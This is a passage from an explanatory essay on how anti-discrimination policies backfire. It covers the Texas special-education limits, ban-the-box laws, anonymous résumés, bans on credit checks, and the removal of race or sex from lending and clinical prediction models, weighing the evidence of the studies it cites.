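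The division is valid only if the policy affected these children solely by removing them from special education. There is some reason to doubt this, because children outside special education also became about one point less likely to enter college. Some of them probably missed out on services they would have received later, and others may have suffered because their classrooms lost aides. If children who kept their special-education status were harmed in the same way, the figure of 52 is too high.

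Texas pupils in special education could often graduate without passing the state's exit exam, so those who lost that status faced a stricter graduation requirement as well as less help. Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas' illegal special education cap* (2019) similarly noted that the fall in graduation was real but was not clear evidence of what the services themselves had achieved. Ballis and Heath reply that the fall was largest among pupils who would very probably have taken the exam anyway. The graduation rules may therefore explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

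The harm seems to have fallen mainly on poorer and minority children. Low-income pupils were about 5 points more likely to lose services, compared with 3 points for better-off pupils, perhaps because their parents found it harder to contest a school's decision. Ballis and Heath found statistically significant losses per removed child for low-income pupils and for Black and Hispanic pupils combined, but not for white or better-off pupils. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it sounds, because the estimated loss in school completion for better-off pupils was larger, at 83 points, but could have arisen by chance. *Texas Special Education Cap's Associations With Disability Identification Disparities* (2023) supports the wider pattern. After the cap, Black pupils and pupils still learning English became less likely to be identified as disabled in Texas than similar pupils in adjoining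 states.

Ballis, Dieckmann and Rosa (2025), in *Sibling Spillovers and Special Education Access*, found, however, that when a child was more likely to lose special education services, siblings in general education did better in the long run. They think the most likely reason is that parents divided their resources differently among their children.

The benchmark was a cobra effect if its aim was to place the right children in special education, as the agency said. Schools turned away many children who needed help, and investigators found no excess of wrong placements for the benchmark to correct. If the real aim was to save money, the benchmark was a cut in services for disabled children.

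### The limits on over-representation

The same monitoring system also targeted racial disparities directly. Black pupils in the United States are about one and a half times as likely as white pupils to be in special education, and many educators suspect that schools label some of them disabled by mistake. *The Effects of Disproportionality Among Minority Students in Special Education* (Heath and Ballis, 2019) describes the Texas rule, which let the Black share of a district's special-education pupils exceed the Black share of all its pupils by at most one percentage point and set a matching limit for Hispanic pupils. The rule is close to requiring equal selection rates, but it restricts only over-representation.

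A hypothetical district has 1,000 pupils, 200 of them Black. Of its 100 pupils in special education, 25 are Black. Black pupils therefore make up 25% of special education but 20% of the district, which puts the district over the limit. It can comply by removing 6 Black pupils from special education or by adding 20 pupils of other races. Adding pupils would raise special-education enrolment to 12% of all pupils, even further above the 8.5% benchmark, so removal is easier. To meet that benchmark, the district would have to remove 15 pupils of any race.

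Ballis and Heath could estimate the effects of the two rules separately because the districts with high enrolment were mostly not the ones where Black pupils were most over-represented. In *Direct and Spillover Effects of Limiting Minority Student Access to Special Education*, they found small gains for Black pupils from the limit on Black over-representation. The figures below come from *Special education*, their Brookings article comparing the rules, and are changes relative to the starting rate, not percentage points.

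| Outcome | 8.5% benchmark | Limit on Black over-representation |
|---|---|---|
| Black pupils in special education: losing services | 15% more likely | 5.5% more likely |
| Black pupils in special education: finishing high school | Small fall, uncertain | 2% more likely |
| Black pupils in special education: entering college | Small fall, uncertain | 4.6% more likely |
| General education: finishing high school | No clear change (all races) | 1% more likely (Black pupils) |
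| General education: entering college | 1.6% less likely (all races) | 2.5% more likely (Black pupils) |

Ballis and Heath suggest that the limit on Black over-representation mostly affected pupils who should never have been in special education. A wrong placement can do lasting harm if it puts a child in a separate classroom or leads teachers to expect less of the child. The explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the pupils' outcomes, since nobody re-examined the children to see who had been misplaced.

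The gains may also be too large for removals alone to explain. The main study's starting rates for Black and Hispanic pupils with milder conditions were 28% for losing services and 68% for finishing high school. If the rates for Black pupils were similar, a 5.5% rise in removals is about 1.5 percentage points, and a 2% rise in school completion is about 1.4 points. Removals alone could produce that gain only if nearly every additional child removed finished school and would otherwise have dropped out. Something else probably contributed, such as a change in how teachers treated Black pupils, or else the estimates are too high. The findings have also changed since 2019, when Chalkbeat described an earlier paper by the same economists in which graduation and college entry had fallen among Black and Hispanic pupils in general education.

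### Why two limits in one system could have opposite effects

The same officials could improve either number by refusing an evaluation or ending a child's services, so ease of manipulation does not explain the difference. This was easy for the district, and the burden fell on families who often did not know that the limits existed. A New York surgeon who turned down a patient was in a similar position. When the people judged by a number also control who gets the service, the number is likely to change whether or not the rule behind it is a good one.

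Whether the service helped or burdened the children who lost it probably mattered more. The 8.5% benchmark threatened services for every child with a mild disability in a high-rate district, and most of those children seem to have needed the help. The limit on Black over-representation applied only where Black pupils were over-represented, and mistaken placements may have been more common there.

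Over-representation is still a poor guide to which children have been misplaced. *Segregation and Racial Gaps in Special Education*, published in Education Next, reports that schools with mostly white pupils place Black and Hispanic children in special education more often than their peers, while schools with mostly minority pupils place them there less often. A Black fourth-grader in a school with over 90% minority pupils is about 9 percentage points less likely to be identified as disabled than a similar Black child in a school with under 10%. A district with both kinds of school could satisfy the Texas rule by withdrawing services in the schools that already identified too few Black children.

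Ballis and Heath warn against concluding that a limit is the best way to reduce misplacement, and recommend better evaluations of individual children. They found no similar gains from the limit on Hispanic over-representation, even though it had the same form and applied in the same districts. Schools may have misplaced fewer Hispanic children before the limit, but confirming that would also require individual evaluations.

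## Hiding an applicant's record or name from employers

Statistical discrimination, which may have led some New York surgeons to avoid minority patients, depends on decision-makers lacking facts about individuals. Some remedies for hiring discrimination withhold facts from employers. Governments have stopped employers from asking about criminal records early in the hiring process, from checking credit histories and, in a French trial, from seeing applicants' names. Each policy seems to have hurt some of the people it was meant to protect, though for different reasons.

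### The argument for hiding criminal records

The "box" in "ban the box" is the one that applicants tick on a job application if they have a criminal conviction. Ban-the-box laws make employers drop the question and ask later. In New Jersey they may ask after the first interview, and in New York City only after a conditional job offer. The main aim is to help people with records, but supporters also present the laws as a way to reduce unemployment among Black men. Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, set out the reasoning, which has two premises and a conclusion:

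1. Employers turn people away for having a criminal record.
2. Black men are more likely than other men to have one.
3. Hiding records will therefore help Black men find work.

Both premises are well supported. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. But the conclusion also assumes that employers won't guess who has a record from what they can still see, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. Such guessing would be statistical discrimination, which economists have argued since the 1970s can occur even when employers could obtain the missing facts by spending time or money. Employers who discriminate in this way may hire a Black applicant who can show a clean record, whereas employers who simply dislike Black workers will reject them whatever the form says. American law forbids both kinds of discrimination,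 even when the employer's generalisation is accurate, but the law is hard to enforce.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for work. In group A, 30 have records, and in group B, 10 do. The employer rejects anyone whose chance of having a record is above 20%. When records are visible, 70 people from group A and 90 from group B pass. When records are hidden, the employer can go only by the group rates, which are 30% for group A and 10% for group B, so nobody from group A passes and everyone from group B does. The 70 people in group A with clean records are now rejected, the 30 with records are still rejected, and only the 10 people in group B with records benefit.

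The result depends on the employer's cutoff and beliefs. An employer who accepted a risk of up to 35% would pass all 200 people once records were hidden, and the policy would work as intended. But if the same employer wrongly thought that 40% of group A had records, nobody from group A would pass. Since real employers differ in both respects, we can't tell from the argument alone whether a ban will help or hurt.

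### An experiment with 15,000 applications

To find out, Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to chain stores, restaurants and similar employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect in 2015. Most employers received a pair of applications, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Half of the applicants, chosen at random, had a felony conviction for a fairly minor property or drug crime. Agan and Starr then recorded whether the employer called or emailed back.

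About 37% of the applications sent before the laws took effect included a question about criminal records. The employers that never asked served as a comparison group, because the laws did not change their forms. If the racial gap had widened for some other reason, such as the season, it should have widened at these employers too.

Agan and Starr (2018) report the final results in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*. Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. At firms that had the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws, and 43% more afterwards. That gap grew from 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points, according to *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.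 In the 2016 working paper, the gap at the comparison employers shrank from 2.7 to 2.2 points over the same period.

The working paper also gives the unadjusted callback rates at the firms that dropped the box:

| | Before, no record | Before, with a record | After, record hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 13.8% | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| Black applicants | 12.7% | 8.4% | 11.0% |

White men with records gained the most, as in the worked example. Black men with records gained a little, and Black men without records lost. Half of the fictitious applicants had records, so a simple average understates the loss to a real group in which fewer people do. If a quarter of Black applicants had records, the rates in the table imply that their overall callback rate fell from 11.6% to 11.0%, while the white rate rose.

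Employers seem to have treated white applicants as if none of them had a record. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers exaggerate how much conviction rates differ by race. A rough calculation supports this. Having a record lowered an applicant's chance of a callback by about 5 percentage points, and the estimated conviction rates differ by 19 points. If employers had marked down each group in proportion to its true rate, the racial callback gap would have widened by about 1 point, but it widened by 3.6. The calculation isn't conclusive, because employers with a sharp cutoff could produce a large gap even from accurate beliefs. People who passed the GED, an exam that replaces a high school diploma, are much more likely to have a record than those with a diploma, and this difference is larger than the one between races, yet having a GED didn't affect callbacks.

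The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The main estimates in the working paper were around 4 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a change that large about 4% of the time. That implies a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to nearly 8 points. The "sixfold" increase that summaries often report is even less precise, because it is measured relative to a starting gap close to zero.

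### Whether Black men lost jobs

Callbacks don't always lead to jobs, and researchers disagree about how the laws affected employment. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, used the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. They compared changes in employment between 2004 and 2014 in places that adopted a law with changes in places that did not have one at the time. They estimated that the laws reduced employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. The estimated fall for similar Hispanic men was 2.3 points, with more uncertainty, and there was no clear change for white men.

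Some details fit statistical discrimination. Black men aged 35 to 64 without a degree became 2.8 percentage points more likely to have a job. Employers worry most about recent convictions, which are more common among the young, so they may have switched to older Black applicants. Plain hostility to Black workers would not produce that pattern. The loss for young Black men was also smaller in the South, where Black people make up more of the workforce and employers would find it harder to avoid hiring them.

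The size of the effect is harder to explain, because most of the laws in those years covered only government jobs. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) reports that only about 5% of young men without a degree worked in state or local government. A 5% fall in overall employment would therefore require a large change in private hiring too. Doleac and Hansen argue that this is possible, since firms such as Walmart and Target dropped the box voluntarily, and people with records may have shifted their search towards government jobs. But when Kaestner and Wang separated the laws by type, the fall in Black men's employment came mainly from laws that covered only state employees. These laws appeared to reduce employment by 10 percentage points, although only about 2% of the men held state jobs. In areas with many state workers, where the effect should have been strongest, the estimate was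 close to zero or slightly positive. Kaestner and Wang reasonably suspect that the finding is spurious.

Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, found that Doleac and Hansen had coded some of the laws incorrectly. Correcting the errors hardly changed the CPS result, but Burton and Wasser found no statistically significant effect on employment in the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger government survey. The ACS was more likely to detect a fall of the size seen in the CPS, and the difference between the two results is itself statistically significant. Burton and Wasser could not trace that difference to the makeup or weighting of the samples. Starr found a similar conflict in unpublished work on local government jobs, where racial disparity rose in the CPS but not in the ACS. The ACS results probably deserve more weight, but nobody has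 yet explained why they differ from the CPS results.

Kaestner and Wang extended the CPS analysis to 2019, when about a quarter of young men without a degree lived under a law that covered private employers. They found that young Black men's employment fell from 2004 to 2014 by close to the amount Doleac and Hansen had found. It rose by 2 to 3 points from 2014 to 2019 and fell by about 2 points over the whole period, but neither change was statistically significant. The change of direction may reflect a stronger labour market, in which employers had to be less choosy.

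The laws may still have had an effect. One of the whole-period estimates, a fall of 2.1 points, has a 95% range from a fall of about 4.7 points to a rise of 0.4, which includes Doleac and Hansen's figure. Kaestner and Wang also ran the analysis on disability, which ban-the-box laws should not affect. Ten of the 45 estimates were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The comparison is rough because the estimates overlap, but it suggests that this method, which Doleac and Hansen also used, too often produces significant results where there is no effect.

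Kaestner and Wang count two employment studies that found benefits, three that found no effect and two that found harm. But the studies don't all cover the same people. One found that the laws made young adults with convictions 4 percentage points more likely to hold a public job, which could be true even if Black men without records lost work. Agan and Starr describe earlier research by Keith Finlay on the opposite policy, in which states put criminal records online. Black people without records did better when records were open, but young Black men as a whole appeared to do worse, presumably because those with records lost more than those without them gained.

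### Why callbacks and employment can diverge

Agan and Starr's experiment is consistent with the weak evidence on employment. A callback comes early in hiring, and the laws let employers look at the record later. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides from 2025, employers usually run a background check last, when they are otherwise ready to hire. Many of the white men with records who gained a callback may therefore have been turned down after the background check. Supporters of the laws hope that this will happen less often once employers have met the applicant, on the theory that "rejection is harder once a personal relationship has been formed". The experiment could not test this because its applicants were fictitious and could not attend interviews.

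In the worked example, a strict check at the end would remove the 10 people with records from group B and leave 90, as many as without the law. The 70 people with clean records in group A would still have lost their chance, because nobody invited them to an interview. Delaying the check can thus cause harm at the first stage without any lasting benefit to people with records.

Job seekers also apply to more than one employer. Suppose a Black man and a white man each send 20 applications to firms that dropped the box, with callback rates of 10.4% and 14.8%. If the applications are independent, the Black man has an 89% chance of at least one callback and the white man has a 96% chance. The white man is over 40% more likely to get a callback from each application, but only 8% more likely to get at least one. The Black man will have fewer offers to choose from and may search for longer, but a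 survey of who worked last week may pick up little of this. Many employers had never asked about records, which further weakens the effect.

The experiment and the surveys also cover different laws. The laws in New Jersey and New York City applied to private employers, while most of those in Doleac and Hansen's data did not. Doleac and Hansen found that white men's employment was 3.7 percentage points higher under laws that also covered private firms or government contractors than under laws that covered only government jobs, with no significant difference for Black men. This fits the experiment fairly well, since white men gained more callbacks in it than Black men lost.

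Ban-the-box laws set no numerical target for employers, so they can count as a cobra effect only if the target is taken to be the racial gap that supporters hoped to narrow. The experiment is good evidence that the laws widened this gap in callbacks. Whether they also widened it in employment is unproven, and people with records, the main intended beneficiaries, may still have gained something.

### Anonymous résumés in France

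A policy could hide the applicant's race as well. In the worked example, an employer who saw neither records nor groups would face 200 people, each with a 20% chance, and pass them all, though a slightly stricter employer would refuse them all. J-PAL mentions that removing names could be added to ban the box, but notes that nobody has tested the combination in the United States. A French trial gives some reason for caution.

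France passed a law in 2006 that required firms with more than fifty employees to use anonymous résumés, but never issued the rules to enforce it. In 2009 the public employment service began a voluntary trial instead. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports the results. For each vacancy, an employment agent first chose a set of suitable applicants. A random draw then determined whether the firm received ordinary résumés or ones without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family details. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants. They counted applicants as minority candidates if they were immigrants or the children of immigrants, or if they lived in deprived neighbourhoods.

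With ordinary résumés, minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than other candidates to get an interview. With anonymous résumés, the gap was 13 points, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. The hiring gap also widened by 3.7 points. Firms held as many interviews and made as many job offers as before, so the change was in whom they chose.

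Which firms volunteered explains much of this. Whenever a firm with more than fifty employees asked the employment service to screen applicants for a position of over three months, the service invited it to take part, and 62% of these firms accepted. When the firms that accepted saw names, they were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that declined. Some of them may have wanted to favour candidates from poor neighbourhoods, and anonymity made that impossible.

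Anonymity also removed context. Minority candidates had more gaps in their work histories, and participating firms held these against them less when they could see who the candidate was. A recruiter may reason that someone from a poor suburb had fewer chances of steady work, but on an anonymous résumé the same gap looks bad. This is almost the reverse of what happened in New Jersey and New York, where employers saw the applicant's race and guessed at the hidden record. In France, employers saw the gap but not the circumstances that might excuse it.

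Because the trial assigned résumés at random, it is strong evidence that anonymity hurt minority candidates at the firms that took part. It doesn't show what a compulsory rule would do. The 38% of firms that declined may include those most inclined to reject a foreign-sounding name, and anonymity might help minority candidates at those firms. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* makes the same point and calls for more research on compulsory schemes. The French government had already abandoned the policy in 2015, citing the trial and the cost and difficulty of implementation.

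### Bans on credit checks

Several American states have banned employers from using credit reports to screen applicants, partly because Black job seekers have lower credit scores on average. In *Deleting a Signal* (2025), Bartik and Nelson estimate that the bans reduced Black job seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points. Among Black workers who found a job, the rate of involuntary departures, such as dismissals, rose by 4 points.

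Bartik and Nelson's explanation is that a ban hurts a group if the banned information was especially precise for its members compared with whatever else the employer can use. They estimate that the errors in other screening tools, such as interviews, have a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white ones. Without the credit report, an employer has to rely more on these noisier judgements. This explanation doesn't depend on group averages, unlike the more obvious one from ban the box, in which employers guess at a bad credit history from the applicant's race.

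A simple model shows how this can open a gap between equally good groups. Suppose that ability follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in interviews have a standard deviation of 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for Black applicants, and the errors in credit reports have one of 1 for everybody. An employer who combines the evidence correctly arrives at estimates of ability whose standard deviation is

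s = √(1 − 1/(1 + Σ 1/e²))

where e is the standard deviation of the errors in each source and the sum runs over the sources available. If the employer hires everyone with an estimated ability above 1, the shares hired are:

| | With credit reports | Without credit reports |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Black applicants | 9.5% | 3.0% |

The employer bears no ill will and judges both groups' averages correctly. But a good interview is weaker evidence when interviews are noisy, so the employer's estimate of a strong Black applicant stays close to the average and rarely reaches the hiring bar. The effect reverses if the employer wants to screen out only the worst applicants, because noise also keeps weak applicants' estimates close to the average. Noisier screening also fits the rise in dismissals, since employers make more hiring mistakes when they know less about applicants.

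Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *"No More Credit Score"*, found that bans on employer credit checks raised employment among residents of the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, especially in better-paid and government jobs. But employers also asked for more education and experience in their job advertisements. Clifford and Shoag conclude that the bans left Black workers, people under 22 and those with middling to low credit scores relatively worse off. A young applicant with a clean credit report but a short work history, for example, could no longer use the report to make up for the lack of experience.

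Giving employers more information has sometimes helped the group that people expected it to hurt. Doleac and Hansen cite research by Abigail Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest gains among less-skilled men. The tests let men who did not use drugs prove it to employers who might otherwise have judged them by race. David Autor and David Scarborough studied a national firm where personality tests had no effect on the racial mix of the staff, even though minority applicants scored lower on average. The firm had apparently already expected scores about that low, and the tests helped it choose more productive workers within each group.

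## Removing race or sex from a predictive model

Employers who cannot see an applicant's criminal record may guess at it from race. The designers of a predictive model can remove race itself, or sex, from the training data. This helps the protected group in some cases and harms it in others, depending on the model's other features and on what decision the score is used for.

### The argument for a blind model

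In 2019 the company behind Apple Card refused to raise a woman's credit limit, although her husband had a limit 20 times hers and a worse credit record. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, said it never based decisions on factors like gender because "we do not know your gender or marital status". New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair lending law, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*.

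The bank argues that a decision-maker has to know people's sex to treat them differently because of it, and that a model without this information cannot discriminate because it gives the same score to a man and a woman whose files are otherwise identical. Withholding an applicant's sex makes sense as a safeguard against prejudiced officials. The main US fair lending laws are about fifty years old, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, and date from a time when loan officers met applicants in person and decided at their own discretion.

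But treating identical files identically does not make a model equally accurate for both groups, and critics of blind models raise three objections.

A model can infer the removed characteristic from proxy features. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reconstructed gender from non-sensitive credit data with an AUC of 0.65, which means a randomly chosen woman had a 65% chance of getting a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. A model trained to predict something else will pick up such signals if they help it match the recorded outcomes. Amazon removed names and gender from the résumés it used to train a hiring model, but most of its existing staff were men, and the model still discriminated against women.

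Another objection is that a feature can mean different things in different groups. If three years of work experience indicates a good borrower among women and a doubtful one among men, a model without access to sex will produce an estimate in between, usually closer to the truth for the larger group. This objection is in tension with the first, because if proxy features identified sex perfectly, the model could still give each sex its own estimate and removing sex would change nothing. The harm arises when the proxies identify sex only in part.

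The last objection is that without a record of applicants' sex, nobody can compare error rates by sex. Amazon discovered its model's bias before using it on real applicants because it had data on gender. US lenders generally may not ask for race or sex on a personal loan application, so auditors estimate race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that these estimates may make racial disparities look much smaller than they are.

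### Lending under three legal regimes

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used simulations to test the effects of removing gender from lending models. They trained models on the records of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international lender, and simulated three kinds of law. The first, as in Singapore, lets a lender collect data on gender and use it in its model. The second, as in the EU, lets a lender collect the data but not use gender as a feature in decisions about individuals. The third, as in the United States, forbids both.

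They measured discrimination as the gap between women and men in positive predictive value, here the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender has probably held women to a stricter standard. Barring gender increased discrimination on this measure by nearly 2.8 times and cut profit by about 0.25%, INSEAD Knowledge reports. In one simulation, using gender lowered women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged, according to the Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*.

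In a hypothetical example, a lender approves anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. Among applicants with three years of work experience, the risk is 11% for men and 7% for women, and 80 of every 100 are men. A model without gender as an input estimates the risk for all of them at 10.2%, so the lender rejects everyone, including the women, who meet its standard. A model that includes gender would approve the women.

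Feature selection, in which software keeps the features that improve predictions and drops the rest, adds to the harm. Suppose women in part-time jobs default 6% of the time and men in part-time jobs 11%, while full-time workers of either sex default 10% of the time. If 80% of borrowers in both kinds of job are men, the average default rate is 10% for both part-time and full-time workers. Working hours then don't improve the predictions of a model that isn't given borrowers' sex, so the software drops them, and the model loses the evidence that women who work part-time are less likely to default. Kelley and colleagues found that changes of this kind in the training procedure drove the discrimination in their machine learning models. In simpler statistical models such as logistic regression, the cause was omitted variable bias, meaning that the weights on the remaining features shift to absorb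 the effect of the missing one.

A gap in repayment, the measure used here, does not prove discrimination. Even under a single standard, approved women may repay more often than approved men because more of them are well below the risk limit. The comparison between regimes is more persuasive because the applicants stay the same and only the rule changes. But it is a simulation on one lender's data, and a gap that grows 2.8 times can still be small.

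### An audit of real loans

Coots and colleagues avoided this weakness by comparing profits. A lender that sets interest rates accurately should earn about the same return on loans to every group, even if some groups default more often. They examined 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019 using a model that excluded race and gender. Women paid too much for the risk they posed, since their loans returned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for loans to men. Black borrowers paid too little, since their loans returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

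The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same features. The substitute overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding estimates of race and gender corrected both errors, though the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. Under the corrected model, the approval rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points.

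So the same policy worked against women but improved Black borrowers' access to credit, though a cheap loan may not benefit somebody who can't repay it. The audit could not establish why Black borrowers defaulted more often than predicted from their files. They may have had fewer relatives and friends who could help in a crisis.

A lender can train separate models for women and men instead of adding gender as a feature to a single model. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, found that separate models at a Mexican lender made the allocation of credit fairer with little effect on accuracy.

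### Predicting cancer

Doctors use a family history of colorectal cancer to decide whom to screen early. A patient's file may show no family history because no relative had the disease, but also because the doctor never asked or the patient doesn't know. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied what happens if such missing information is more common for Black patients, in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. Their data covered 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the south-eastern United States, most recruited at community health centres. About 69% were Black and the rest white.

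Black participants were more likely than white participants to say they didn't know their family history (7.2% versus 4.4%) and less likely to report a known case (5.9% versus 8.4%), even though a slightly higher share of them developed the cancer within ten years. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

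Zink and colleagues then built two models of ten-year risk from age, sex, screening history, habits and family history. In the race-blind model, family history had the same weight for everybody and raised the odds by 26%. The other model included race and let that weight differ by race. In this model, family history raised the odds by 80% for white participants and by 2% for Black participants. Black participants without a known family history also had 38% higher odds than similar white participants.

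The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones, and including race brought the estimates closer to the observed rates for both. Black people made up 74.4% of the higher-risk half with race in the model and 66.1% without it. If a clinic screened 500 people from that half, including race would mean about 42 more of them were Black. The overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, a gain that chance could explain. A small improvement in ranking can evidently accompany a large change in who gets screened, because many people have risks close to the cutoff.

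The study is better evidence for including race than for the explanation Zink and colleagues emphasise. Nobody checked whether the reported family histories were accurate. Few participants of either race reported a family history, so the higher odds for Black participants without one probably accounted for most of the change in who was flagged. Zink and colleagues attribute those odds to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care. The results still held when they defined family history and cancer in other ways and added income, education and insurance to the model.

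*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) found more mixed results among patients who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. It used the records of 4,230 patients in southern California to predict whether the cancer would return within three years. Without race, the model's estimates for Black patients were too high at the low end of the scale and too low at the high end. Including race largely corrected this. The table shows the results of flagging everyone with an estimated risk above 5% for closer follow-up. Net benefit weighs the recurrences found against the needless tests, as a percentage of the best achievable result.

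| Patients | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | Net benefit, without race | Net benefit, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% |

Including race meant fewer missed recurrences in every minority group but more false alarms. Among Black patients without a recurrence, the share flagged rose from 65% to 75%, and the net benefit for Black patients fell slightly. Only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so the drop in the share missed, from 8.3% to 7.0%, amounts to roughly one person. Khor and colleagues conclude that omitting race may worsen care for minorities, which their calibration results support better than their net benefit figures do. Separate models for each group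 ranked patients less accurately in every group, probably because the smaller groups had too few cases to learn from.

### Kidney function and the transplant queue

Kidney medicine is the best case for removing race from a model. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For years the standard equations raised this estimate for Black patients, by about 16% in the version that *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) describes. The theory was that Black Americans had more creatinine in their blood because they had more muscle.

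In the United States, people with advanced kidney disease can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls below 20. If the equation gives 18 before the race adjustment, a white patient qualifies. The adjustment raises a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, so that patient can't start building up time until the unadjusted estimate falls to about 17. Because waiting time largely determines a candidate's place in the queue, the patient is still further back after being listed.

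A task force of two kidney organisations reviewed the practice, and a new equation without race came out in September 2021, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. In June 2022 the national transplant network, the OPTN, required race-neutral estimates for new registrations. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this did not help Black patients already on the list, who had lost waiting time under the old equation. In 2023 the network therefore told transplant programmes to find those patients and credit them with the lost time.

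Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates had their waiting time corrected, with a median gain of 1.7 years. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports a study that found an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates when the policy began, and no significant change among others. Transplant rates then declined slowly, but equally in both groups, so the decline doesn't suggest that the benefit was wearing off. The study is not a randomised trial, but its comparison with other candidates makes it less likely that a general rise in transplants explains the result.

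*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for a correction. Only 109 received one, and 104 lacked the laboratory records to prove their case. Removing race from the equation stopped the harm to new patients, but hospitals had to use race again to identify the earlier patients who needed a correction.

Removing race also reduced accuracy. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which leaving race out of a kidney equation led to greater underestimation of kidney function for Black patients than for white ones, and made racial differences in the risk of kidney failure and death look smaller. The old adjustment may therefore have improved the average estimate while making the transplant queue less fair. An underestimate can harm patients in other decisions, for example if a doctor cuts the dose of a drug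 that the kidneys clear.

### Lung function

Equations for lung function have a similar history. For decades they set a lower normal level for Black patients, so the same breathing test was less likely to count as disease. In 2023 the main European and American lung societies endorsed equations without race. Horsfall and colleagues collect estimates of the effects:

- Black and Asian candidates for a lung transplant would wait 4.3 days less, and white and Hispanic candidates 1.1 days more.
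- Twice as many Black adults would qualify for compensation for lung damage, and 25% fewer white adults.
- More Black applicants would fail the medical test for jobs such as firefighting.
- In a survey with hypothetical cases, surgeons' referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery fell from 79% to 53%.

In each case the new equation makes a Black patient's lungs look worse than the old one did. That helps someone seeking compensation or a transplant, and hurts someone who wants a job or needs an operation that requires strong lungs.

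### When removal helps and when it harms

The effect of removing race or sex depends on which way the estimates move and how the decision-maker uses them. Removal harms a group when the change in estimates deprives its members of something they should have had. Lending models without sex overestimated women's risk, which meant more expensive loans and refusals. The cancer model without race underestimated Black participants' risk, which would have meant less screening. Removal helps when the characteristic itself was pushing estimates in the harmful direction, as the kidney adjustment did for Black patients who needed a transplant.

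This assumes that the recorded outcome is reliable. If the label is biased, a model that includes race can reproduce the bias more exactly. For example, doctors miss more diabetes in Black patients, so adding race to a model trained on diagnoses may lower its estimates for those patients further. Zink and colleagues write that including race may not help if the labels are biased or if the model overfits, meaning that it mistakes chance patterns for real ones.

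Horsfall and colleagues report that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality also concluded in 2024 that the effects of removing race depend on the clinical context. Even so, a growing number of specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

Removing race or sex from a model can count as a cobra effect if we treat the characteristic's weight in the score as the target, which removal sets to zero. The simulation and the audit both indicate that this made the underlying problem worse for women borrowers. However, both studies compare the blind model with one that no lender has actually used on these applicants.

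### Using the data and collecting the data

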